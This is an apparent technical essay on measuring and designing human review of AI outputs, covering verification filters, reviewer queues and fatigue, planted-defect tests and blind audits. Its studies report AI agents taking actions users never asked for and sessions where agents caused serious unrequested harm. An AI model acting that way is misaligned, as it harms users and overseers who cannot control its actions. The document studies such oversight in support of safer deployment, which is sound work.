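With a limit of 10%, the calibrated gate had a false-accept rate of 8.1%, compared with 14.7% for a gate that let a language model decide directly. This single result below the limit is only consistent with the guarantee, though Faria and colleagues treat it as confirmation. They also assumed, without checking, that the calibration questions were representative. If the 8.1% is a share of accepted claims, it is a selective risk, which the formula doesn't control.

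The guarantee also covers only what the reviewer labelled. Faria and colleagues acknowledge that a claim can have good citations and still be wrong. The operating margin from the 2024 column would probably score well on their measure, because the report exists and contains the exact figure quoted.

### When good candidates are rare

In some work, nothing is released without human review and most candidates are bad. A mathematician might have an AI system generate hundreds of proofs of a conjecture, hoping that one is valid. A filter should then discard as many invalid proofs as possible before review without losing the valid one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) limits the share of valid candidates that the filter may reject and, within that limit, maximises the share of invalid ones it rejects.

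They also give a formula for the cost. If p is the share of candidates that are valid, the number of reviews for each valid candidate that gets through is:

1 + (1 − p) × (share of invalid candidates passed) / (p × share of valid candidates passed)

If 5% of candidates are valid, an expert without a filter reads 20 candidates for each valid one. A filter that rejects 5% of valid candidates reduces this to 13.3 if it also rejects 38.4% of invalid ones, and to 6.9 if it rejects 70.4% of them.

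Those two rejection rates come from their experiments on competition mathematics. The lower rate is for a filter that prompts a language model 16 times to judge whether a whole solution is correct, then counts the votes. The higher rate is for OSVerify, which splits the solution into parts, prompts the model to propose specific errors, and then checks each proposed error 16 times. It rejects the solution if enough checks confirm that any one error is serious. The table gives the share of invalid solutions rejected when at most 5% of valid ones may be lost. All the results use gpt-oss-120b, a relatively weak model that the researchers chose so that the problems would be hard for it.

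| Test set | Voting on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained checker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Putnam100 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 on Putnam100 did not close the gap, as the voting filter's rejection rate stayed at about 40%. Looking for specific errors helps because it gives the model an easier question.

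These results are probably optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used to evaluate them. The limit also depends on very few cases, since five per cent of the valid solutions is only two on Putnam100 and one on each of the other sets.

A smaller test avoided the first problem by setting the threshold on 100 other valid solutions. To be 90% confident of losing no more than 5% of valid solutions, the filter could reject at most one of the 100. On new problems, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and two of 50 valid ones. It therefore lost 4% of the valid solutions, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%. The voting filter rejected no solutions, valid or invalid.

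A limit set this way depends only on valid solutions, so it still holds if the share of invalid candidates rises, provided the valid ones remain similar. The 1.2% limit in the conformal example would fail in that situation.

A release pipeline can use the same method with the roles reversed. It limits the share of defects it releases, then releases as many sound outputs as it can within that limit. In the running example, the pass and warn routes release 120 of the 500 defects, or 24%, whereas a 5% limit would allow 25. To be 90% confident of meeting that limit, the router would have to be tested on about 100 known defects and release at most one. If 5% of outputs are defective, finding 100 defects requires labelling about 2,000 randomly chosen outputs.

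## How reliable are reviewers when many outputs are escalated?

Most of the calculations so far have treated reviewer effectiveness as a fixed number. It may fall as more outputs arrive, and a busier queue also makes recipients wait longer. The waiting is easier to calculate. The simplest formula in queueing theory gives the average time between an output's arrival and the end of its review:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

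The formula assumes that outputs arrive at random moments, that review times vary randomly, and that the team works like one very fast reviewer. If the team can complete 1,100 reviews a day and the router sends it 1,000, the average time is 1/100 of a day, or about five minutes of an eight-hour day. If arrivals rise by 5% to 1,050, spare capacity falls from 100 reviews to 50, and the average time doubles to about ten minutes. It reaches 48 minutes at 1,090 arrivals and a full working day at 1,099. In a real team, each review also takes several minutes, but the wait before a review starts grows in much the same way.

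The team can't catch up while more than 1,100 outputs arrive for review each day. If the 10,000 outputs in the running example are one day's work, the router escalates 1,000 of them. Doubling the prevalence of defects would raise the escalation rate from 10% to 12.1%, or about 1,210 reviews a day. The backlog would then grow by about 110 a day, and the team would be half a day behind by the end of the week, even though the increase looked harmless against a target band.

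Reviewers may prevent a backlog by working faster. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) states that proper review requires the number of items times the time each needs not to exceed the reviewers' available time. Above that limit, some items go unreviewed or each gets less attention. Naito cites research on patent examiners who had fewer hours per application after a promotion. They searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. A short wait for review can therefore mean either that a team has enough reviewers or that they are skimming.

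If volume keeps growing, hiring more reviewers solves the problem only temporarily. At 30% growth a year, doubling review capacity once delays the overload by 2.6 years.

### Measuring workload and care

Telling a well-staffed team from a skimming one takes several measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Time from escalation to decision, for the average case and the slowest 5% | Rises much faster than arrivals |
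| Backlog | Undecided cases at the end of each day | Grows from day to day |
| Time per case | Time a reviewer spends on a case, by type of output | Falls as the queue grows, or is no longer for complex cases |
| Catch rate on planted defects | Share of secretly inserted defects that reviewers stop | Falls on busy days or late in a shift |

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose the last two checks, among others, for people who oversee AI agents. They would also track how often reviewers disagree with the system and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. A reviewer who misses several planted errors in a row could be given a break, a different task or retraining. The paper also warns that these checks are workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge individuals, and that people game measures that become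 targets. For example, a reviewer judged on time per case can leave a case open and do something else.

Planting defects is the only direct way to test whether reviewers notice errors. Airport security routinely adds simulated threats to X-ray images for this purpose. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a similar method for security operations centres, in which synthetic attacks are injected and analysts are scored separately on identifying an attack and on investigating it. Separate scores would also be useful for the operating-margin answer, since a reviewer might notice that the figure is wrong but replace it with another wrong one.

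Defects planted to test reviewers should resemble real ones, such as a margin figure taken from the wrong column, and someone has to remove them before release. A team should also plant some outputs known to be correct, to see how often its reviewers introduce errors into them.

If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted defects, the 95% interval for their catch rate is about 71% to 87%. Planting all 100 on one day would raise that day's load in the running example from 1,000 to the full capacity of 1,100, but spreading them over 20 working days, at five a day, would lengthen the average time in the queue by only about 5%.

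### The study of 1,053 testers

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it published a planted-defect test of human reviewers and its own classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

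Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the other cells of the table can be worked out by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too, so having these testers check everything it allowed would have raised the combined catch rate by less than one percentage point.

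Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more other prompts blocked it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could testers learning from a run of harmless prompts to expect another. The figures also compare different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers behind either figure.

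The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, since the code wasn't theirs and a bad command would have cost them nothing. This probably lowered their catch rate, although knowing that they were under evaluation may have raised it. Anthropic was also testing its own product. And the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. (In March, Anthropic had put the classifier's rate of blocking harmless actions at 0.4%.)

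These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate for any particular organisation, but they probably don't explain the whole gap between reviewers and the classifier. If people with their own work at stake caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still catch 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action that caused it. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions in which users approved actions manually and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

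All these sessions came from accounts that had opted in to data use, and Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged every one for review. The percentages are therefore shares of flagged sessions, which can differ greatly from shares of all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the pipeline flagged 100 manual sessions and 400 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in about six manual sessions and ten auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind the pipeline flagged. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison is consistent with the tester study but adds little to it.

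Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they clearly don't approve everything they are shown. Users can have an opinion on a plan, and plans come up much less often than requests to run a command.

But the 97% doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, as most commands are probably safe. Whether an approval rate is too high depends on the share of cases that are defective. In the running example, a quarter of the review queue is defective, so reviewers who approved 97% of cases could have stopped at most 30 of the 250 defects.

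Some users respond to constant prompts by switching them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports, found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In another 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, so users couldn't have made an informed decision no matter how long they took. An organisation that counts these approvals as human review will overstate its escalation rate.

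### Does volume make real reviewers worse?

*Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that often more than 95% of the alarms from network intrusion detectors are false, yet few experiments had measured how this affects the analysts who read them. Studies of other kinds of reviewers have had mixed results.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an escalation pipeline. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or deny all 18. For another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant.

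Both groups therefore saw the same seven bad actions, the first group among 11 harmless ones and the second among three. The first group blocked 59.6% of the bad actions and the second blocked 53.9%. If false alarms had been wearing people down, the second group should have blocked more. The groups had only 44 and 34 people, so the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts helped.

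Participants in a third group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of these rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions when asked. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts and blocked about 40% of the overreach, the least of the three groups.

The whole study took about 11 minutes, so the sessions were too short to test fatigue. Yan also counts approving an unrequested action as a failure, even if the participant welcomed it. Approval depended much more on the type of action than on how many prompts people saw. Of those who saw all 18 prompts, 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% allowed a public post that the user was travelling.

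*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.3 million reminders that a medical records system showed to 112 primary care clinicians during everyday work. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits made no difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time.

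These comparisons are between clinicians, so they don't establish that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance, and a clinician may have had good reason to ignore a reminder. Still, they suggest that repetition and crowding may matter more than total workload. An escalation pipeline could therefore show reviewers one combined flag when forty answers rely on the same misread table.

The largest study of real reviewers, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), followed 360 experts as they read the mammograms of 1.07 million women in the English screening programme. Over 200 consecutive cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of cancers detected didn't change. The share of women called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because there were fewer false alarms. In one arm of the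 underlying trial, two experts read the same cases in opposite orders. The call-back rate fell for both, so easier cases at the end of a session can't explain the drop.

The experts also got faster, from 74 seconds per case to 55. A drop in time per case therefore doesn't by itself show that review has got worse, which is a good reason to measure time alongside planted defects.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of this question in real working conditions. An early report on radar operators described a decline in performance after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later study of 16 operators found none. Baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour caught as many simulated threats as those who worked 20 minutes. In Norway, cancer detection fell by about 5% over the first 100 mammograms, while false alarms fell by 19%.

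Laboratory experiments find declines much more consistently. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suspect that study participants are less careful because nobody is harmed if they miss something, an objection that also applies to Anthropic's testers. But the mammogram readers were specialists who set their own pace and chose when to rest. A reviewer with a quota, or a programmer interrupted during another task, may do much worse.

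### Routers that allow for limited reviewers

In "learning to defer", a system learns whether the software or a person is more likely to get each case right. The usual versions assume people have unlimited time and constant accuracy. Two projects each relax one of these assumptions.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method for assigning cases when experts have limited time. One model estimates how likely the software is to be right about a case, and another estimates this for each expert. An optimiser then assigns each batch of cases together, within a limit on how many each expert can take. Alves and colleagues set the limits per batch because a team's work can be balanced over a month but still pile up on some days.

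In a test on bank-account fraud with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The analysts differed in skill but never tired, so the test shows the value of good case assignment under fixed limits but doesn't measure the benefit of preventing fatigue.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, which also models changes in expert accuracy. The accuracy of its simulated experts rises during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. Every case sent to an expert moves them further along the curve, so the router learns to account for how each review will affect accuracy on later ones. A separate constraint keeps the number of reviews within a chosen range.

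FALCON's advantage was larger when the experts tired quickly. On a set of everyday images, its average accuracy across all release rates was 79.6% when experts stayed sharp, compared with 78.8% for the best alternative. When they tired rapidly, the figures were 72.4% and 67.4%. In both cases, Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the routers on the same fatigue pattern.

They also tested one curve based on real people, from a 1997 study in which mammogram readers' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best. However, the much larger study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no such decline in clinical practice, so an organisation should measure whether its own reviewers get worse with fatigue before it builds a router that assumes they do.

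### A simulation in which more review is less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, credits FALCON and DeCCaF with these ideas and applies them to approving the actions of coding agents. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, deliberately including many hard cases, and judged 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and a simulated guard escalated those that reached a threshold. The reliability of the simulated reviewer on the nth escalated action is:

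reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

If the reviewer's capacity, C, is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further action, to 60% at the 45th and a minimum of 20% at the 65th. Turan varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that went ahead, whether the guard allowed them or the reviewer missed them.

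| Reviewer capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that rate | Dangerous actions that go ahead if everything is escalated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety peaks below full escalation because each extra review gives the reviewer a chance to stop an action that would otherwise have gone ahead, but also makes the reviewer less reliable on later ones. As the threshold falls, the additional actions escalated are more often harmless, and eventually the loss of reliability outweighs the benefit of reviewing them.

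Turan says this shape follows from the assumed fatigue function and isn't a finding about real people. If the reviewer stayed equally reliable for all 125 actions, as the mammogram readers did over 200 cases, escalating more would always let fewer dangerous actions through. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers with rest. The high optimal rates reflect a weak guard and a difficult set of actions, so the 64% rate shouldn't be used as a guide for a router that escalates 10%.

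Turan also had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and reports that they disagreed about which actions are risky. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Since the roles called for different attitudes to risk, the result is weak evidence of how much human reviewers would disagree.

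An organisation can calculate how far its catch rate could fall before extra escalation stopped being useful, without assuming a fatigue curve. Suppose reviewers catch 200 (80%) of the 250 defects in the running example's queue of 1,000 outputs. If the router is set to escalate more and sends the same team 2,000 outputs containing 350 defects, reviewers have half as much time for each output. The larger queue is worthwhile only if they still catch more than 200 defects, or 57% of the 350. To measure the catch rate at each queue length, the team could vary the length at random from day to day and plant similar defects each day. About 60 planted defects per queue length would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 57%.

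## How can errors among unreviewed outputs be measured?

Planted defects measure how many errors reviewers catch among the outputs they see, but the router in the running example sends reviewers only half of the defects. An organisation that scores this router from its review logs has labels for the 1,000 escalated outputs but not for the other 9,000. The table compares the rates the organisation would calculate with the true rates, assuming reviewers judge every output correctly.

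| Rate | From reviewed outputs only | From all 10,000 outputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prevalence of defects | 25% | 5% |
| Escalation recall | 100% | 50% |
| False escalation rate | 100% | 7.9% |
| Escalation precision | 25% | 25% |

Only precision can be calculated correctly from the review log, because it depends only on escalated outputs. Recall comes out at 100% because a miss is a defective output that nobody reviewed, so it isn't in the log. Even a router that escalated only ten of 500 defects would have a calculated recall of 100%.

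### Verification bias and selective labels

Medicine has the same problem with screening tests. Doctors recommend a prostate biopsy mainly to men with a high reading on a blood test, so they rarely learn whether a man with a low reading has cancer. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, call this partial verification bias. If only patients with a positive result get the definitive test, sensitivity (medicine's term for recall) looks too high and specificity (the share of healthy people the test clears) looks too low.

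They also describe differential verification bias, where positives get a better definitive test than negatives, which makes both figures look too high. An escalation pipeline has this bias if experts judge the escalated outputs while released ones are assumed to be correct unless someone complains. The analyst who received the wrong operating margin had no reason to complain, because the answer looked fine.

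Economists and machine-learning researchers call this problem selective labels, a name Lakkaraju and colleagues gave it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge grants bail. In an escalation pipeline, the labels come from the cases held back instead, and the missing labels can still be obtained. Anyone with the annual report can check a released answer, whereas nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done. The organisation therefore lacks labels for released answers only because it hasn't paid anyone to check them.

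Missing labels also affect comparisons between routers. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of small loans. If an officer approved a loan that software would refuse, the repayment record shows which decision was right, but there is no repayment record for a loan that the officer refused and the software would approve.

Suppose a proposed router would release 200 outputs that the current one escalates, and escalate 300 that the current one releases. Reviewers have already labelled the 200 and found 10 defects. The 300 are unreviewed and could contain from 0 to 300 defects, so the proposed router would release between 10 more defects and 290 fewer. Outputs that both routers treat alike don't affect the difference, so the team should label the 300, or a random sample of them, first.

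Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that some judges release more defendants than others, which puts more outcomes on record. The nearest equivalent in a pipeline is a period when an unusually cautious threshold sent more outputs to review. Labels from that period can show what any looser threshold would have let through, but they don't cover the outputs that the cautious threshold released without review.

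### When the reasons for review are not on record

A common statistical method is to reweight the reviewed outputs so that they also represent the unreviewed ones. If reviewers saw one in twenty of the outputs with a certain topic and score, each reviewed output counts twenty times. This works only if reviewed outputs are as likely to be defective as unreviewed ones with the same recorded characteristics, a condition called "missing at random".

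Suppose 1,000 answers look alike in the log, and account managers send 50 of them to review because clients phoned to query them. Reviewers find 20 defects in the 50, so reweighting gives an estimate of 400 defects in the 1,000. If the other 950 answers contain only 10 defects, the true total is 30. No adjustment based on the log can correct this overestimate, because the log doesn't record the phone calls.

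A router that applies a fixed threshold has no hidden reasons for its selections, but reweighting still fails. Outputs above the threshold had no chance of review, so there are no reviewed outputs from that group to give extra weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that selective labels often create such gaps, because the cases people find easiest to dismiss never get a label. To get exact estimates, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, assume that there are no hidden reasons for selection and that every kind of case has some chance of being selected.

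De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using expert judgement to fill in missing outcomes. They studied a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff learn what happened to a child only if a call worker decides to investigate. When workers almost always decline to investigate a certain kind of call, the researchers treat that decision as the correct label. This is reasonable when the decision makers are experts, but doing the same for a router would mean assuming that the outputs it passes with high confidence are sound, which is what the evaluation is meant to test.

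Without further labels, an organisation can still put bounds on the errors among unreviewed outputs. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) assume a limit on how far unlabelled cases can differ from labelled cases with the same recorded characteristics, then calculate the best and worst performance consistent with that limit. The table shows a simple version of this calculation for the running example, in which reviewers found 250 defects and 9,000 outputs went unchecked.

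| Assumed limit on the defect rate among unreviewed outputs | Most defects there could be | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 9,250 | 2.7% |
| No higher than among escalated outputs (25%) | 2,500 | 10% |
| One fifth of the rate among escalated outputs (5%) | 700 | 36% |

The upper bound on recall is 100% in every row. The middle assumption is easy to defend for any router that works at all, but a recall of "between 10% and 100%" is too wide a range to help choose a threshold. Narrowing it requires a stronger assumption, based on something other than the review queue. Rambachan and colleagues mention two possible sources: a related outcome recorded for everyone, and the random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient decision makers.

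They also recommend reporting the point at which a conclusion stops holding. To claim a recall of at least 40%, the organisation would have to assume that no more than 4.2% of unreviewed outputs are defective. The claim is true in the running example, where the rate is 2.8%, but the organisation can't establish that from the review log.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

If reviewers have labelled some released outputs, the Begg and Greenes correction can estimate the errors among the rest. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) works through the correction for an invented cancer scan given to 500 patients.

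1. The scan is abnormal for 100 patients. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50, or 67%. Applied to all 100, that rate gives about 67 cancers.
2. The scan is normal for 400 patients. Of these, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five, or 12.5%. Applied to all 400, that rate gives 50 cancers.
3. The estimated total is 117 cancers, and the scan detected 67 of them. Its sensitivity is therefore 57%.

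Calculated from biopsied patients alone, the sensitivity would have been 50 out of 55, or 91%. The same correction raises the specificity from 58% to 91%, so the scan is bad at finding cancer and good at clearing healthy people, the opposite of what the uncorrected figures suggest.

Each of the five missed cancers now represents ten patients. Cronin and Vickers recalculate the sensitivity with fewer than five missed cancers among the same 40 biopsies.

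| Cancers found in 40 patients with normal scans | Corrected sensitivity |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

One patient can change the corrected sensitivity by more than ten percentage points, and if a study finds no misses, the corrected sensitivity is still the perfect score that the correction was meant to remove. Cronin and Vickers cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no misses and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single miss would have reduced it to 70%. By contrast, a study of heart scans found 32 misses, and seven fewer or eight more would have changed its estimate of 65% by only about three points.

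Their simulation shows that the problem is general. They simulated 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the disease, and a test with a true AUROC of 0.75. They then hid some of the diagnoses, applied the correction to the rest, and repeated this 2,000 times for each pattern of missing diagnoses.

| Diagnoses revealed | Range of the middle 95% of AUROC estimates | 95% intervals that contained 0.75 |
|---|---:|---:|
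| All | 0.728–0.774 | 95% |
| 10%, mostly patients with high results | 0.577–0.860 | 77% |
| 10%, spread fairly evenly | 0.677–0.820 | 93% |
| 60%, almost none with low results | 0.552–0.819 | 67% |

In the second row, which resembles a real screening programme, the estimates average 0.758, so the correction works on average. But the same test could look nearly useless or very good in a single study, and the study's stated interval would miss the true value almost a quarter of the time. The last two rows, which are the most relevant to a router, show that revealing 3,000 diagnoses while avoiding patients with low results gives worse estimates than revealing 500 spread evenly. An organisation therefore can't learn about its misses by labelling more of the review queue.

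*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in a trial that compared three screening tests for prostate cancer in 403 men. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three tests, one had a biopsy, and only because separate software had spotted something suspicious on his scan. The corrected estimates of sensitivity were close to the uncorrected ones, but a single biopsy can't show that the tests missed few cancers. The paper repeats earlier advice to give the definitive test to a random sample of people who screen negative.

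### A random blind audit

The equivalent for a pipeline is to draw released outputs at random and have people check them without seeing the router's decision. In the running example, 120 of the 8,500 passed and warned outputs are defective, so an audit of 400 would find about six defects on average. At six minutes per output, the audit would take 40 hours, compared with 100 hours for the review queue.

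The next table shows what a team would conclude from finding three, six or nine defects. It assumes a separate check has already found the 130 defects on the revise route.

| Defects found in 400 | Estimated defects among 8,500 releases | Estimated escalation recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 64 | 56% |
| 6 | 128 | 49% |
| 9 | 191 | 44% |

Even if the router did not change, about 29% of such audits would find either three or fewer defects or nine or more. A manager who saw three defects one month and nine the next might conclude that quality had fallen sharply, when the difference was due to chance. For six defects in a sample of 400, the 95% Wilson interval is 0.7% to 3.2%, or about 59 to 275 defects among the releases.

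The precision of a defect-rate estimate depends more on how many defects an audit finds than on how many outputs it covers. To estimate the rate with a margin of error of roughly 50% of the estimate either way, a team needs to find about 15 defects, which takes about 1,100 audited outputs at this defect rate. A 20% margin takes about 96 defects and 6,800 outputs, which most teams could only collect over several months. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the defect rate between two periods, a team would need to audit about 1,600 outputs in each period.

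A random audit of 400 releases estimates the error rate about as precisely for 850,000 releases as for 8,500. *Mission-Critical Evals at Scale* (Lovejoy, 2025), a talk about medical software for insurers, gives the example of a team that instead reviews a fixed 5% of decisions, with each clinician reviewing 100 a day. When volume grows from 10,000 to 100,000 decisions a day, the team needs 50 clinicians instead of five. Reviewing a fixed share may make sense for catching individual errors, but an organisation doesn't need to do so to estimate an error rate.

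An audit can find no defects even when some exist. If the true defect rate is p, the chance of finding none in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. By this "rule of three", finding none in 300 outputs still allows a defect rate of about 1%, or 85 defects among 8,500 releases. In the running example, a team that audits only 100 releases has about a one in four chance of finding no defects and might wrongly report that there are none.

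Auditors need to be blind to the router's decisions because people search harder when they expect to find something. Pavlou and colleagues describe this in radiologists who know that an earlier test was positive. An auditor who knows that the router passed an output may look less carefully and overlook errors, which would make the router seem more accurate than it is. Mixing the sampled releases with escalated outputs and removing scores and flags makes this less likely.

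*PaperAnchor* (2026) gives some idea of how much blinding can matter. Its system recalculates the numbers that AI agents write into research papers to check them. In an early audit of the numbers the system had rejected, the language models acting as auditors could see how each number was supposed to be calculated. A second audit of the contested items, done without that information, disagreed with the first on 17 of the 40 errors it had identified.

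The same work then drew 300 numbers at random before anyone looked up a checker's verdict. Two language models audited all 300 from the raw data and agreed on 13 errors, a rate of about 4%. A person also checked 122 of the numbers and found 13 errors, though not all the same ones. Recalculation had caught 11 of the errors the person found, and a language-model auditor had caught two. This comparison may slightly favor recalculation because it also has partial verification bias. Among the numbers that both models considered correct, the person checked every one that recalculation had flagged, but only 76 of the 169 it had passed.

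An audit measures the router as it was when the team drew the sample. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves that a random sample of the items a filter excluded gives a valid upper bound on how many relevant ones it missed, but only if the designers finalized the filter before seeing the labels.

### Sampling the riskier outputs more heavily

In a simple random audit, most of the outputs checked are very likely to be sound. In the running example, 8% of warned outputs are defective, compared with 1% of passed ones, so a team might audit 300 passed and 100 warned outputs. It would expect three defects among the passed outputs and eight among the warned ones.

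The team has to weight each group by its actual size. Three defects in 300 sampled outputs gives 80 among the 8,000 passed outputs, and eight in 100 gives 40 among the 500 warned outputs, for the correct total of 120. Applying the raw rate of 11 in 400 to all 8,500 releases would give 234 defects, almost twice the true number.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) applies this to an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark. Reviewers blindly checked 90 of 1,400 task labels, checking more of the kinds most likely to be wrong, and found two errors. The raw error rate is 2.2%, but both errors were among the 25 labels checked from a group of 149. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimated error rate of 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels. The paper doesn't treat this as an upper limit, since groups with no observed errors may still contain some. In one such group, reviewers checked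 40 labels, so by the rule of three its error rate could be as high as 7.5%.

Heavier sampling of warned outputs nearly doubles the number of defects found, which is useful for learning what goes wrong. Precision improves much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 8,000 passed outputs. Each passed defect in the sample represents 27 others, while each warned defect represents only five. Dividing the passed outputs by score as well improves precision more. The last row below shows the result if the 2,000 passed outputs with the lowest scores contain 60 defects and the other 6,000 contain 20.

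| How the team spends 400 audits | Defects it expects to find | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---:|---:|
| At random among all releases | 6 | 49 |
| 300 passed, 100 warned | 11 | 47 |
| 170 low-scoring passed, 170 high-scoring passed, 60 warned | 10 | 40 |

The last design is as precise as a simple random audit of about 590 outputs. The team must choose the groups using information it has before the audit, such as the score, the topic or the type of document.

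### Daily measurement at Pinterest

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) extend this approach in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They estimate the share of views on Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, that go to content that breaks a given policy, so a harmful image counts once for each time someone sees it. An organisation could do the same with an answer that many people read.

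One sampling method gives each item its own chance of selection instead of dividing content into groups. That chance is proportional to the item's views multiplied by a risk score from the platform's safety models. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's chance above zero. An LLM then labels the sampled items, and each result is weighted in inverse proportion to the item's chance of selection. The risk score affects which items the LLM labels but is never used as a label itself, so a bad score widens the margin of error without biasing the estimate. In a simulation where the score became much less accurate, the 95% interval widened by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

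Across three policy areas, the share of violating items in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as in a sample selected by views alone. The actual prevalence is confidential, so the evidence on precision comes from the simulation. With 10,000 labels and violations in about 0.5% of items, adding the risk score narrowed the interval by 46%.

Relying too heavily on the score widened the interval. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. The sample then included very few low-risk items, and each had a very large weight. In a similar audit, the operating-margin answer would be one of these items, because the verifier passed it with high confidence. A team should therefore keep a reasonable number of confident passes in its sample, even though nearly all of them will be sound.

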